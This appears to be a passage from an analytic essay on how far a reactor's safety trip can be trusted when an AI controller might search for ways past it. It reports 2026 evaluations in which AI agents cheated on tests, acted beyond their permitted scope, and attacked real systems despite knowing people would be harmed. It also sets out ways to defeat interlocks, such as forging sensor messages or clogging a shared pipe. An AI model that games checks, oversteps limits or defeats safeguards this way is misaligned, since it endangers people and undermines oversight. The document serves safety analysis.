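The ratio between the two hazard frequencies depends on the test interval. Monthly tests would lower the original frequency to about 0.00004 a year but leave the upper limit for the informed controller at 0.01, raising the ratio to 240. More frequent testing therefore lowers the certified frequency without reducing the hazard from a controller that acts at once. It does help against a slower controller. If the controller needs a month to notice a failure, monthly tests will always find the failure first, whereas with annual tests the controller will notice about eleven failures out of twelve before a test does.

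For the two-channel trip, with 5% of failures shared, the upper limit is the rate at which both channels end up dead:

βλ + ((1−β)λ)²T = 0.0005 + 0.00009 ≈ 0.0006 a year

Here the shared failures come first and the separate ones second. The informed controller raises the hazard frequency 21-fold, from about 0.000028 ruptures a year to about 0.00059, or one in roughly 1,700 years.

That is still good enough for the pressure vessel, whose target was one in 1,500. The single-channel trip, at one in 100, falls far short. The second channel lowers the hazard frequency by a factor of 17 against this controller, nearly the same as the factor of 18 against random runaways. Redundancy remains effective because the controller cannot make one valve stick sooner by watching the other.

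Damage through purely random failures therefore has an upper limit, which engineers can derive from the failure records they already use. They can design for it by asking how often the trip fails at all, instead of how often it fails at the wrong moment. This treats the trip as if demands were continuous. Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that when a function has frequent demands, any dangerous failure may lead to a hazardous event.

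### Searching for a design mistake

Suppose instead that 1 in 10,000 runaways would trigger a flaw in the trip's logic. With one runaway every ten years, the flaw would add 0.00001 a year to the hazard frequency, or one event in 100,000 years, while the hardware contributes 0.0005. An engineer who knew about the flaw might reasonably work on other problems first.

Now give the controller a simulator that includes the trip. If it tries n random runaways, it finds the flaw with probability

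1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This is 63% for 10,000 trials, 95% for 30,000 and 99.995% for 100,000. At one trial a second, 100,000 trials take 28 hours.

The same formula applies to the engineers' 30,000 random tests. Those tests have a 74% chance of missing a rarer flaw, one triggered by 1 in 100,000 runaways. A controller that runs a million trials is almost certain to find it. Whoever searches longer is more likely to find such a flaw, and the controller may have years of idle computing time after the assessment ends.

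Random trials are also an inefficient way to find the fault. The noise filter fails in one runaway in twenty, so 59 random trials give a 95% chance of finding it. A controller that can see which readings the logic discards might need only a handful, because it can respond to each discarded reading by trying a faster rise.

Once the controller has found the flaw, exploiting it works every time, and neither the annual test nor a second channel with the same program helps. The controller then sets the hazard frequency until someone works out what happened and changes the program. If the same trip protects fifty reactors, all fifty are exposed.

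Malm and colleagues write that the probability of a vulnerability may be low for random events, but is "meaningless" if someone deliberately searches for the vulnerability. This is right for a flaw in the interlock's logic, but would overstate the case for a stuck valve, because a search can't find a stuck valve in a year when none has stuck.

The calculation depends heavily on the simulator. On the real reactor, every trial that fails to find the flaw ends in a shutdown, and 10,000 trials at one a week would take 192 years. A flaw found in simulation may not exist in the plant, or the simulator may leave out the trip's software. Owners could therefore withhold a copy of that software from the controller. But a controller trained without the trip doesn't learn how shutdowns work, and it might still build its own model of the trip from plant records.

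Engineers can run the same search before the controller goes into service and fix what they find. They need tests chosen to make the trip fail as well as statistical tests, because an optimizer can change the operational profile after testing ends.

### A controller that can cause failures

The ceiling on random failures holds only if the controller cannot affect the failure rate, which it might do without aiming to. For example, a certain feed pump speed might give more product but also shake the trip's valve. If the vibration triples λ, the ceiling rises from 0.01 to 0.03 ruptures a year. Failure records from other plants would not show this, because those plants ran their pumps differently.

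A controller that causes failures deliberately can remove the ceiling. Both transmitters in the two-channel trip read the pressure through the same pipe. Suppose the controller discovers that a particular mixture clogs this pipe with deposits within a few weeks, and that the transmitters then keep reporting the old pressure. If it can do this once between annual tests, the expected rate rises from 0.0006 ruptures a year to roughly 1. That is worse than the one rupture in ten years the owner expected from an ordinary controller with no trip.

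The 5% allowance for shared failures does not account for this case either, because it covers only clogging by chance. If the controller can clog a shared pipe at will, the only thing that matters is whether such a pipe exists.

### Checksums and authentication codes

The difference between chance and choice is clearer in digital messages than in valves. Suppose the trip's transmitter sends its reading over a network where electrical noise may change some of the bits. The transmitter adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. The trip's logic repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a randomly corrupted message passes the check about once in 4.3 billion cases.

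The same checksum gives no protection against a controller that can alter messages on the network. The controller can change 2.7 bar to 2.2 bar, calculate the correct checksum for the new message and send both, and the logic will accept the false reading every time. A longer checksum catches more random errors but does not hinder the controller.

A message authentication code protects against deliberate forgery. It is a short number calculated from the message and a secret key that only the transmitter and the logic hold. Without the key, the controller has to guess the code, and each guess at a 32-bit code has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success. At ten guesses a second, the first success would take about 14 years on average, and the logic could raise an alarm long before then. Codes used in practice are usually longer than 32 bits.

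The protection lasts only while the key stays secret. If the control and safety programs share a processor and the controller can read the trip's memory, the keyed code protects no better than the checksum. The controller could also record a genuine reading of 2.2 bar and resend it later, unless the message includes a counter or the time. The code also doesn't help if the pipe to the transmitter has clogged, because it then authenticates a wrong reading.

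OPC UA Safety, a specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body, sets out how machines exchange safety messages. The specification states that it addresses only functional safety and describes no measures to reduce the risk of malicious attacks. It requires a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished system, and its compliance tests exclude security on the assumption that the underlying mechanisms provide enough of it. An engineer who reads only the error rate of such a protocol could easily think that it covers forged messages, which it does not.

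### Can probabilities describe an adversary?

The message forger raises a question that risk analysts have argued over for years, mostly in connection with terrorism. Can a plant owner put a meaningful number on the chance that a controller will try to get past the trip if the controller's choice depends on what it learns about the trip?

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security assessed the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. It asked experts for the probability of each decision the terrorists would make, and combined the answers in an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack. The US National Research Council reviewed the method and in 2008 advised against using it. The council considered probability theory suited to the task, but objected to relying exclusively on experts' probabilities for the decisions of an intelligent adversary. In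 complex cases, it said, the probability that an adversary picks a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The analyst should work out the choice by modeling what the adversary wants and can observe.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of attack probabilities. They work with a common formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

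In their view, every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and in principle this is as true for terrorists as for machines. Analysts should estimate the probabilities for the present defences and re-estimate them when the defences change.

Ezell and colleagues also point out that decision-makers who avoid numbers use vaguer substitutes. In 1951 an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of the people responsible for the report had meant a probability of 65%, but the State Department took the phrase to mean far less. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording, yet they had meant anything from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues concede, however, that it is almost impossible to know whether a terrorist has noticed a new defence and adjusted to it.

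Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that this difficulty is fatal to the method. An attacker who knows the defender's ranking of likely attacks might avoid those at the top because the defender has prepared for them, which would make the ranking wrong. Another might choose the top-ranked attack, whatever it was, so any ranking would prove correct.

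Secrecy does not solve the problem. In the main example, an attacker can afford only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose plan B, so the defender spends the whole budget defending against it. The 60% estimate is accurate, but if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work, they will switch to plan A in the 40% of cases where it would not. Spending everything against plan B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the same budget between the two plans saves 576,000.

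Another of their examples closely resembles the reactor case. An attack's chance of success varies from day to day, and the attacker strikes only when that chance reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold near 1, waits longer, and nearly always succeeds. "P(success, given an attack)" therefore has no value until someone specifies the attacker's threshold. For the reactor trip, it is 0.005 if the controller exceeds the limit on a random day, and close to 1 if the controller waits until the trip has failed.

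Brown and Cox contrast terrorists with "natural and engineered systems", which they say do not do research before acting. An AI controller is an engineered system, but it might do research before acting, so their reason for treating terrorists differently also applies to it.

They propose listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The ceiling of 0.01 ruptures a year is a simple result of this kind. It required no estimate of how likely the controller is to want high pressure or how patient it is, because it holds for whatever timing a controller chooses, provided the controller cannot cause failures. The owner therefore does not need to settle the dispute when dealing with random hardware failures.

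For design mistakes, the worst case is a flaw that the controller uses at will, but knowing this gives the owner little help in deciding where to spend money first. A second channel protects against stuck valves but not against flaws in shared software, while exhaustive checking of the logic addresses the software but not the valves. An owner with a limited budget needs some idea of how likely the controller is to search for a flaw and how likely the program is to contain one. Ezell and colleagues have a point, since a rough estimate that someone can question is better than an unstated one. But the estimate should not appear on the certificate beside λ as if both came from the same kind of evidence. In their reply to critics, Brown and Cox warn that asking analysts to guess what an attacker knows may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows things that they do not.

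The example of the two plans also suggests a defence, which is to let the controller check the trip's condition. An attack is least likely when the attacker can investigate both plans thoroughly, because in 28% of cases it finds that neither would work and gives up. By analogy, a controller that can confirm the trip is working has less reason to test the limit. Showing it the trip's condition would be dangerous only if the plant kept running when the trip was not working.

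Safety engineers have debated the same question for industrial systems. In a 2015 mailing list exchange, Peter Ladkin argued that a system's misbehavior has the same consequences whether its cause was accidental or deliberate. Bishop (2015), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, agreed about the consequences but argued that the causes differ. The set of accidental causes, such as equipment and power failures, is relatively fixed, and their likelihood is roughly constant. New forms of attack keep appearing, and their likelihood is variable and hard to quantify.

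Bishop's distinction applies to the reactor even without an attacker. Failure records for a type of valve remain useful for years, as long as the valve and its working conditions stay the same. Ten years without an incident under one AI controller provide much less evidence about its replacement, which may have a better simulator and find the flaw in the noise filter in an afternoon.

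## Evidence that AI systems search for ways around their limits

The case against the trip's claimed risk reduction depends on the assumption that an optimizer will look for faults when exceeding the limit serves its objective. Tests published in 2026 partly support this assumption. In a minority of runs, current AI models broke the rules of a task to complete it. Investigators found no sign that any of these models aimed to cause harm, and the tests involved software tasks, not control of a physical process.

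### Specification gaming

Specification gaming means satisfying an objective as written without achieving its purpose. If the reactor's owner rewards a controller for each tonne that leaves the vessel, the controller can raise its score by leaving more solvent in the product. That example doesn't involve the trip, but gaming matters for an interlock when the easiest way to get a high score is to exploit a flaw in a simulator or in the check that should enforce the limit.

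Researchers in evolutionary search encountered such cases long before the current AI models. Their method generates many candidate programs, keeps those with the best scores, changes them slightly at random, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts of searches that subverted the researchers' intentions or exposed bugs in their code.

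Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake landing aircraft with a cable. His simulator gave better scores to programs that put less force on the aircraft. Some programs braked so hard that the force was too large for the simulator's number format and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score. The search kept these programs because they scored best. The same kind of error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, but without any search selecting for it.

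Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent, yet copying speeds in the main population still rose. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test, so they passed it and then copied quickly in the main population. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble ordinary ones, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some still passed. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed in the main population. An owner who approves a reactor controller based on its behaviour in a simulator runs a similar risk that it will behave differently in the reactor.

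These programs had no concept of a rule and found the flaws through random changes and selection. The accounts prove that an optimizer can find such flaws, but we can't estimate from them how often it happens, because researchers have little reason to write up a search in which nothing odd occurred.

### Cheating on tests of ability

Today's leading AI models are language models that developers train partly by rewarding outputs that score well. Developers call such a model an agent when it works through a task by itself over many steps.

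In June 2026, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, for example, the model obtained the hidden expected answer.

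The estimate therefore depends on how METR scores the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, entirely because of how METR treats the attempts that broke the rules. An owner who judged a reactor controller only by tonnes produced per week would have a similar problem, since the total would include any output the controller gained by getting around a limit.

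METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated so openly, because this suggests that testers would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried if later models appeared to cheat much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares several models on security exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within stated rules. Every model tested broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts.

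More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that how developers train a model matters a great deal, not just how capable it is. But a more capable model may succeed more often when it tries to cheat, so the danger can grow even if the rate of attempts stays the same.

One exercise was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually used an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

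### Actions outside the permitted scope

A week after AISI published that count, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes what the team found in 122 runs where agents based on seven models had attempted to break into simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the simulation. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived people in the attempt. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

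The test conditions were permissive. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs an agent went out of scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

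Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. By the formula used earlier for random tests, 44 clean runs rule out only misbehavior rates above about 7% at 95% confidence, even if all five models are equally likely to misbehave.

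The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left material online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The July count of ten runs in 122 is therefore not a reliable estimate of a rate.

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, again with the cyber classifiers off, in a simulation where the agent could not reach real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an out-of-scope attack on software that other people would install. The share was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

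AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the permitted targets to a list of local systems. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks, according to Help Net Security. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Because the reply was vague, those runs are weaker evidence of rule-breaking than the runs with explicit limits.

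OpenAI reports the opposite trend in its own tests, where GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results may be correct, because the tests differed and a model can improve on one set while getting worse on another. AISI used earlier incidents to design a situation in which models might fail. As with the operational profile, each result holds only for the mix of situations tested.

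AI agents have also broken into outside systems during companies' own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, and it added a fourth case in September.

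### How much the rate depends on the situation

Most runs in these tests contained no forbidden action, but the rates vary too widely for one figure to describe a model. Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 21% of its runs in AISI's July exercise. For its September analysis, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. In October, Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from a chosen point in the run that had alarmed AISI. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of these replays.

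Anthropic found a much lower rate in its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed a model could have had internet access. It found three incidents covering six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Many of the other runs probably gave the model no opportunity or no reason to leave the exercise. A later scan started from 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing as serious beyond the four known incidents.

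These figures are hard to apply to a reactor because their relevance depends on how often the controller will face a situation like the one in Anthropic's exercise. If the owner sets a weekly target that the reactor can reach only above 2.6 bar, the controller faces a similar problem with no permitted solution every week. If the target is easy to reach at 2.1 bar, the situation may almost never arise.

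Even a low rate adds up when a controller runs continuously. Suppose that it plans production afresh each day, and that on 1% of days it looks for a way past the trip. Treating the days as independent, the chance that it does so at least once in a year is

1 − 0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 97%

So an owner can take little comfort from most runs being clean. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this rate for a plant.

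Newer models did better in Anthropic's tests. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the exercise in which Mythos 5 reached 80%, and three other models began the attack in 0 to 13% of the October replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models being more aware that they were in a test. As Ofria's programs illustrate, a model that behaves well because it recognises the test may not behave well in the plant.

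When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in Anthropic's exercise, they always first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful with a real reactor. A model that takes harmful actions only when it thinks nothing is at stake is less worrying than one that takes them regardless, provided it can tell a simulation from a real system.

### Pursuit of the task and disregard for harm

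In the known incidents, the AI systems appear to have been trying to complete their tasks. AISI concluded that its agents acted to solve the exercise and that deception was a by-product. Anthropic found that its models never switched from the exercise to another goal, and in some cases tried to stop the task. METR thought that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an effort to understand how the test's scorer worked.

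A model's motives are hard to establish from what it writes. In July, Anthropic attributed three of its incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models had repeatedly written this in their reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue, and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements.

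Experiments that change one part of the situation are more informative. Anthropic reran parts of the run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company, adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop in the most serious of Anthropic's own incidents, where clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

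When AISI examined the July exercise, it edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in other models, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

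These results suggest that the prospect of harm may not stop a controller from taking an action that the task still rewards, though they don't suggest that the models valued the harm. For the reactor, lost production from a rupture would count against an output objective, but an injured worker might not. An owner who relies on the controller to restrain itself needs evidence that it gives weight to such injuries, and Järviniemi and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that it does.

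### From software tasks to a reactor

None of these tests put a model in charge of a plant and counted how often it looked for a way past a trip. The closest is Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 failed to complete it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. But the model is told to attack the control system in that exercise, so its success measures skill and is little evidence of what it would do if told to run production.

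Many of the limits in the software tests also differed from a trip because they were written instructions about scope, which a model could ignore without defeating any mechanism. A trip closes the valve whether or not the controller respects the limit. Incidents in which agents broke through technical barriers, as at Hugging Face, are therefore better evidence about interlocks than a high rate of ignored instructions, although there are far fewer such incidents.

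An agent in a security exercise can also try one approach after another with little consequence if one fails, while a reactor controller would need a simulator to do this. A controller that can only move the feed valve also has far fewer options than a language model with access to the plant's network.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give a model a simulated reactor with a flawed trip, such as one with the faulty noise filter, and ask it to meet a production target. The target would be reachable at 2.1 bar in some runs and only at 2.9 bar in others. If the model exploited the flaw more often in the 2.9 bar runs, that would show the incentive matters. The 2.1 bar runs would show whether it also gets around limits when it has nothing to gain.

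Of the three kinds of controller, the evidence best supports the one that can better meet its objective by operating past the limit. It doesn't support a controller that aims at harm of its own accord, though it can't rule out one that an intruder has given a harmful objective. The many clean runs are also consistent with a controller that has no incentive to bypass the trip, but that incentive depends as much on the situation as on the model. If the owner raises the production target, a controller with no reason to exceed 2.6 bar this month may have a strong reason next month.

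## Operators who bypass interlocks, and removing the reason to do so

Machine operators often bypass guards, so designers have to plan for this as well as for worn parts and design mistakes. An operator who tapes down a guard's switch knows that the interlock is there, gains something from disabling it and picks a method that works. Designers make the bypass harder, but they also try to remove the reason for it, and some AI researchers have proposed doing the same for AI systems.

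### Defeat in the machinery standards

Machine designers must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a study for the German accident insurers, quotes the definition in the general machinery standard, ISO 12100. The definition covers any use that the designer did not intend but that can result from easily predictable human behaviour. Since the 1990s, European law has also required that guards not be easy to bypass.

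ISO 14119 is the standard for interlocks on guards. Its current, third edition was published in September 2024 and replaced the 2013 edition. The European version dates from 2025 and has a 2026 amendment.

The final draft of ISO 14119 defines defeat as a reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with a readily available object, that disables or bypasses an interlock. Its list of such objects includes coins, keys, adhesive tape, string, wire and spare parts for the interlock. Removing the switch with an ordinary screwdriver also counts. A bypass that takes weeks of study and custom electronics seems to fall outside the definition.

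Many guard interlocks consist of a switch on the machine's frame and a separate actuator on the door, often a shaped metal tongue that enters the switch when the door closes. An operator with a spare tongue can push it into the switch and work with the door open. A coded actuator makes this harder because it operates only a matching switch. The draft classifies coding as low-level with up to 9 different codes, medium-level with 10 to 1,000, and high-level with more than 1,000. If all codes are equally common, a spare from another machine has a one in nine chance of working when there are nine codes, and less than a one in a thousand chance with high-level coding. Designers can also hide the switch, mount it out of reach, or fasten it with screws that cannot be undone.

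These measures make an interlock harder to defeat, but they don't make defeating it less attractive. The standard therefore has an annex on assessing risk in light of operators' motivation to defeat interlocks. For a lathe, a designer might list production, setup, clearing jams and cleaning, and ask whether an operator can do each task with the guard working and whether it would be quicker without the guard.

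### How often operators defeat interlocks

The most quoted figure is that operators defeat about 37% of protective devices on machines. It comes from estimates in a German survey rather than a count, though KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) presents it as something the study had shown. Apfeld and colleagues asked 940 people connected with metalworking, about 65% of them inspectors or safety specialists, what percentage of devices were permanently or temporarily bypassed "in your opinion". The overall answer was just under 37%, while safety specialists working in companies estimated just under a third.

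For the other part of the study, inspectors examined 202 machines whose interlocks they had found bypassed or that employees had pointed out. This sample can't show how common bypassing is, because every machine in it was bypassed. It probably also underrepresents software changes, which are harder to spot than a missing switch. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and three-quarters of them needed no special tool or purchased part. Nine in ten were quick to undo, yet operators usually left them in place when the machine returned to automatic production. Switch manufacturers admitted off the record that they sold considerably more actuators than switches.

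Most of the reasons were practical. In the larger survey, 43% of the answers were about time, such as working faster or meeting a production target. Operators of the bypassed machines also mentioned a better view of the work, and in about 9% of cases the job could not be done without the bypass. They considered the added hazard small, rating it 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while the inspectors rated it 4.2.

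The insurers' umbrella organisation ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. According to DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024), 839 respondents estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed device, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. This doesn't establish a fall from 37%, because the earlier estimate was for devices rather than machines and covered only metalworking. Bypassing may still have declined. Machines often have several devices, so the share of machines with a bypassed device should be higher than the share of devices bypassed, and 57% of respondents thought that bypassing had become less common over ten years. But both surveys collected impressions, and Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, calls the 2006 study the only systematic investigation of the subject.

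Even the lower estimate matters far more than the failure rate of the parts. Suppose a company has many machines whose guard interlocks each have a 0.005 probability of failing when needed, the same as the reactor's trip. If operators have permanently disabled the interlocks on 10% of the machines, the average probability of failure is

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005 ≈ 0.10

The risk reduction falls from a factor of 200 to just under 10, and interlocks with a tenth of the failure rate would barely improve it. The reactor's trip has the same weakness. If operators bypass it for one week a year while the plant is running, its average probability of failure rises from 0.005 to 0.024, and the risk reduction drops to about 40.

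### Making the bypass pointless

KANBrief argues that the key to preventing defeat is to reduce the incentive for it by considering what users need. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise blames most defeats on protective designs that don't suit how people have to operate the machine. According to DGUV, manufacturers and the companies that use the machines now have a duty to prevent such incentives.

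The 2006 study describes operators of some automatic lathes who need to polish a workpiece with emery while it turns. The setup mode turns it too slowly for this, so they disable the guard and polish in automatic mode. A better switch would prevent this but leave them unable to do the job. A mode that allows enough speed and protects the operator in some other way would remove the reason for the bypass.

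Apfeld and colleagues recommend such extra modes and a clearer view of the work. Where suitable, they also recommend light curtains, which stop the machine only when someone reaches into the danger zone. They further recommend that a machine run no faster with its guard disabled.

How well this works is less certain than the advice suggests. Of 100 machines bypassed for automatic production, 60 had no safe way to do the necessary manual work, which fits the theory. The other 40 had one, but operators bypassed the guards anyway, often because they slowed the work or blocked the view. A safe alternative therefore has to be nearly as convenient as the bypass. The study also had no comparison group of machines with working guards, so we cannot estimate from it how many bypasses a better mode would prevent.

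Removing the incentive to bypass an interlock can also reduce protection. One mode discussed in the study lets the operator watch the work without a guard, with only a slightly lower speed and an emergency stop for protection. An owner who allows this mode may end the bypassing but accepts a risk in its place, which is an improvement only if the mode is safer than what operators did before.

In the later survey, an estimated 33% of machines were bypassed in workplaces where a manager had tolerated a bypass at least once, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but managers may also tolerate it because the machines are hard to use as designed.

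### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a similar rule for AI systems. *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that an AI system's design should never bring it into conflict with its human operators. If the system has an off-switch, the designers should first ask how to make the system favour having the switch, and only then how to protect the switch from the system.

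A planning system searches through possible actions for ones that achieve its goal. If that search includes ways past a safeguard, safety depends on the system finding none, and the designers can't be sure they have thought of everything a very capable system might consider. They should therefore build the system so that it doesn't look for ways past the safeguard at all.

The safeguards stay in place under this principle. Arbital compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts, although no operating plan includes a meltdown. The chemical reactor would likewise keep its trip, but if the controller tried to get past it, that would mean something in the controller's design had failed.

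There are two ways to follow the principle, both difficult. One is to make the system favour its safeguards. A system rewarded for having a shutdown button may have an incentive to keep the button but none to let anyone press it. If the designers then make it accept a press whenever people want one, it may try to influence what people want. The other way is to keep the safeguard out of the system's plans. But a controller that learns how the plant behaves will probably learn about the trip, since the trip causes the shutdowns. Arbital calls the implementation "a major open problem" and reports no tests of either approach.

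### Safely interruptible agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formalizes one part of this idea for reinforcement learning, in which a system (the agent) learns from rewards which actions to take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), describes the work as a new approach to corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it.

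"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. A robot that could reach its own off-switch might learn to disable it instead.

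Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and not as an event in its surroundings:

New policy = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × agent's own policy

Here I ranges from 0, when the situation doesn't call for an interruption, to 1, when it does, and θ (theta) is the probability that the interruption takes effect. The interruption policy might be "close the feed valve". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

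An agent that maximizes its total reward, including the effect of interruptions, doesn't meet this definition. In the paper's proof, one course of action earns a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a state where the agent can be interrupted, and another earns 0.9 at every step with no risk of interruption. Each reward counts half as much as the one before it. Without interruptions, the first course is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, the first is worth at most 1.75, so the agent chooses the second and avoids being interrupted.

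Whether a learning agent picks up the same habit depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value Q of each action in each state. After every step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × the value of the action actually taken in the next state.

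Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate an action's value from the reward just received, r, plus the value of what comes next multiplied by γ (gamma), a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a controller raises the feed, and the best next action is worth 10. Half the time, an operator interrupts and forces an action worth only 2. Q-learning uses 10 as the value of what comes next, while Sarsa uses 6 on average. Sarsa therefore gradually learns to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

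Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if, among other conditions, the number of states is finite and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but it becomes so if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also prove that an idealised agent that no computer could run can be made safely interruptible in any computable environment without randomness.

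The proof behind these results lets some interruptions fail during learning, because the agent would never learn what the blocked actions were worth if every interruption took effect. In one permitted schedule, θ is 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c no larger than 1. With c at 1 and a natural logarithm, about 7% of interruptions still fail after a million steps. A trip that failed this often would reduce risk by a factor of 14 instead of 200. A smaller c makes failures rarer but gives the agent fewer chances to learn. A plant owner could avoid the problem by training the controller in a simulator and stopping its learning before it runs the real reactor, where the trip would act every time.

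The method also depends on how engineers record a shutdown. If the training data show the controller opening the valve and the plant then stopping, Q-learning will treat the stop as a consequence of opening the valve and learn to avoid it. The data have to show that the trip replaced the controller's action with its own.

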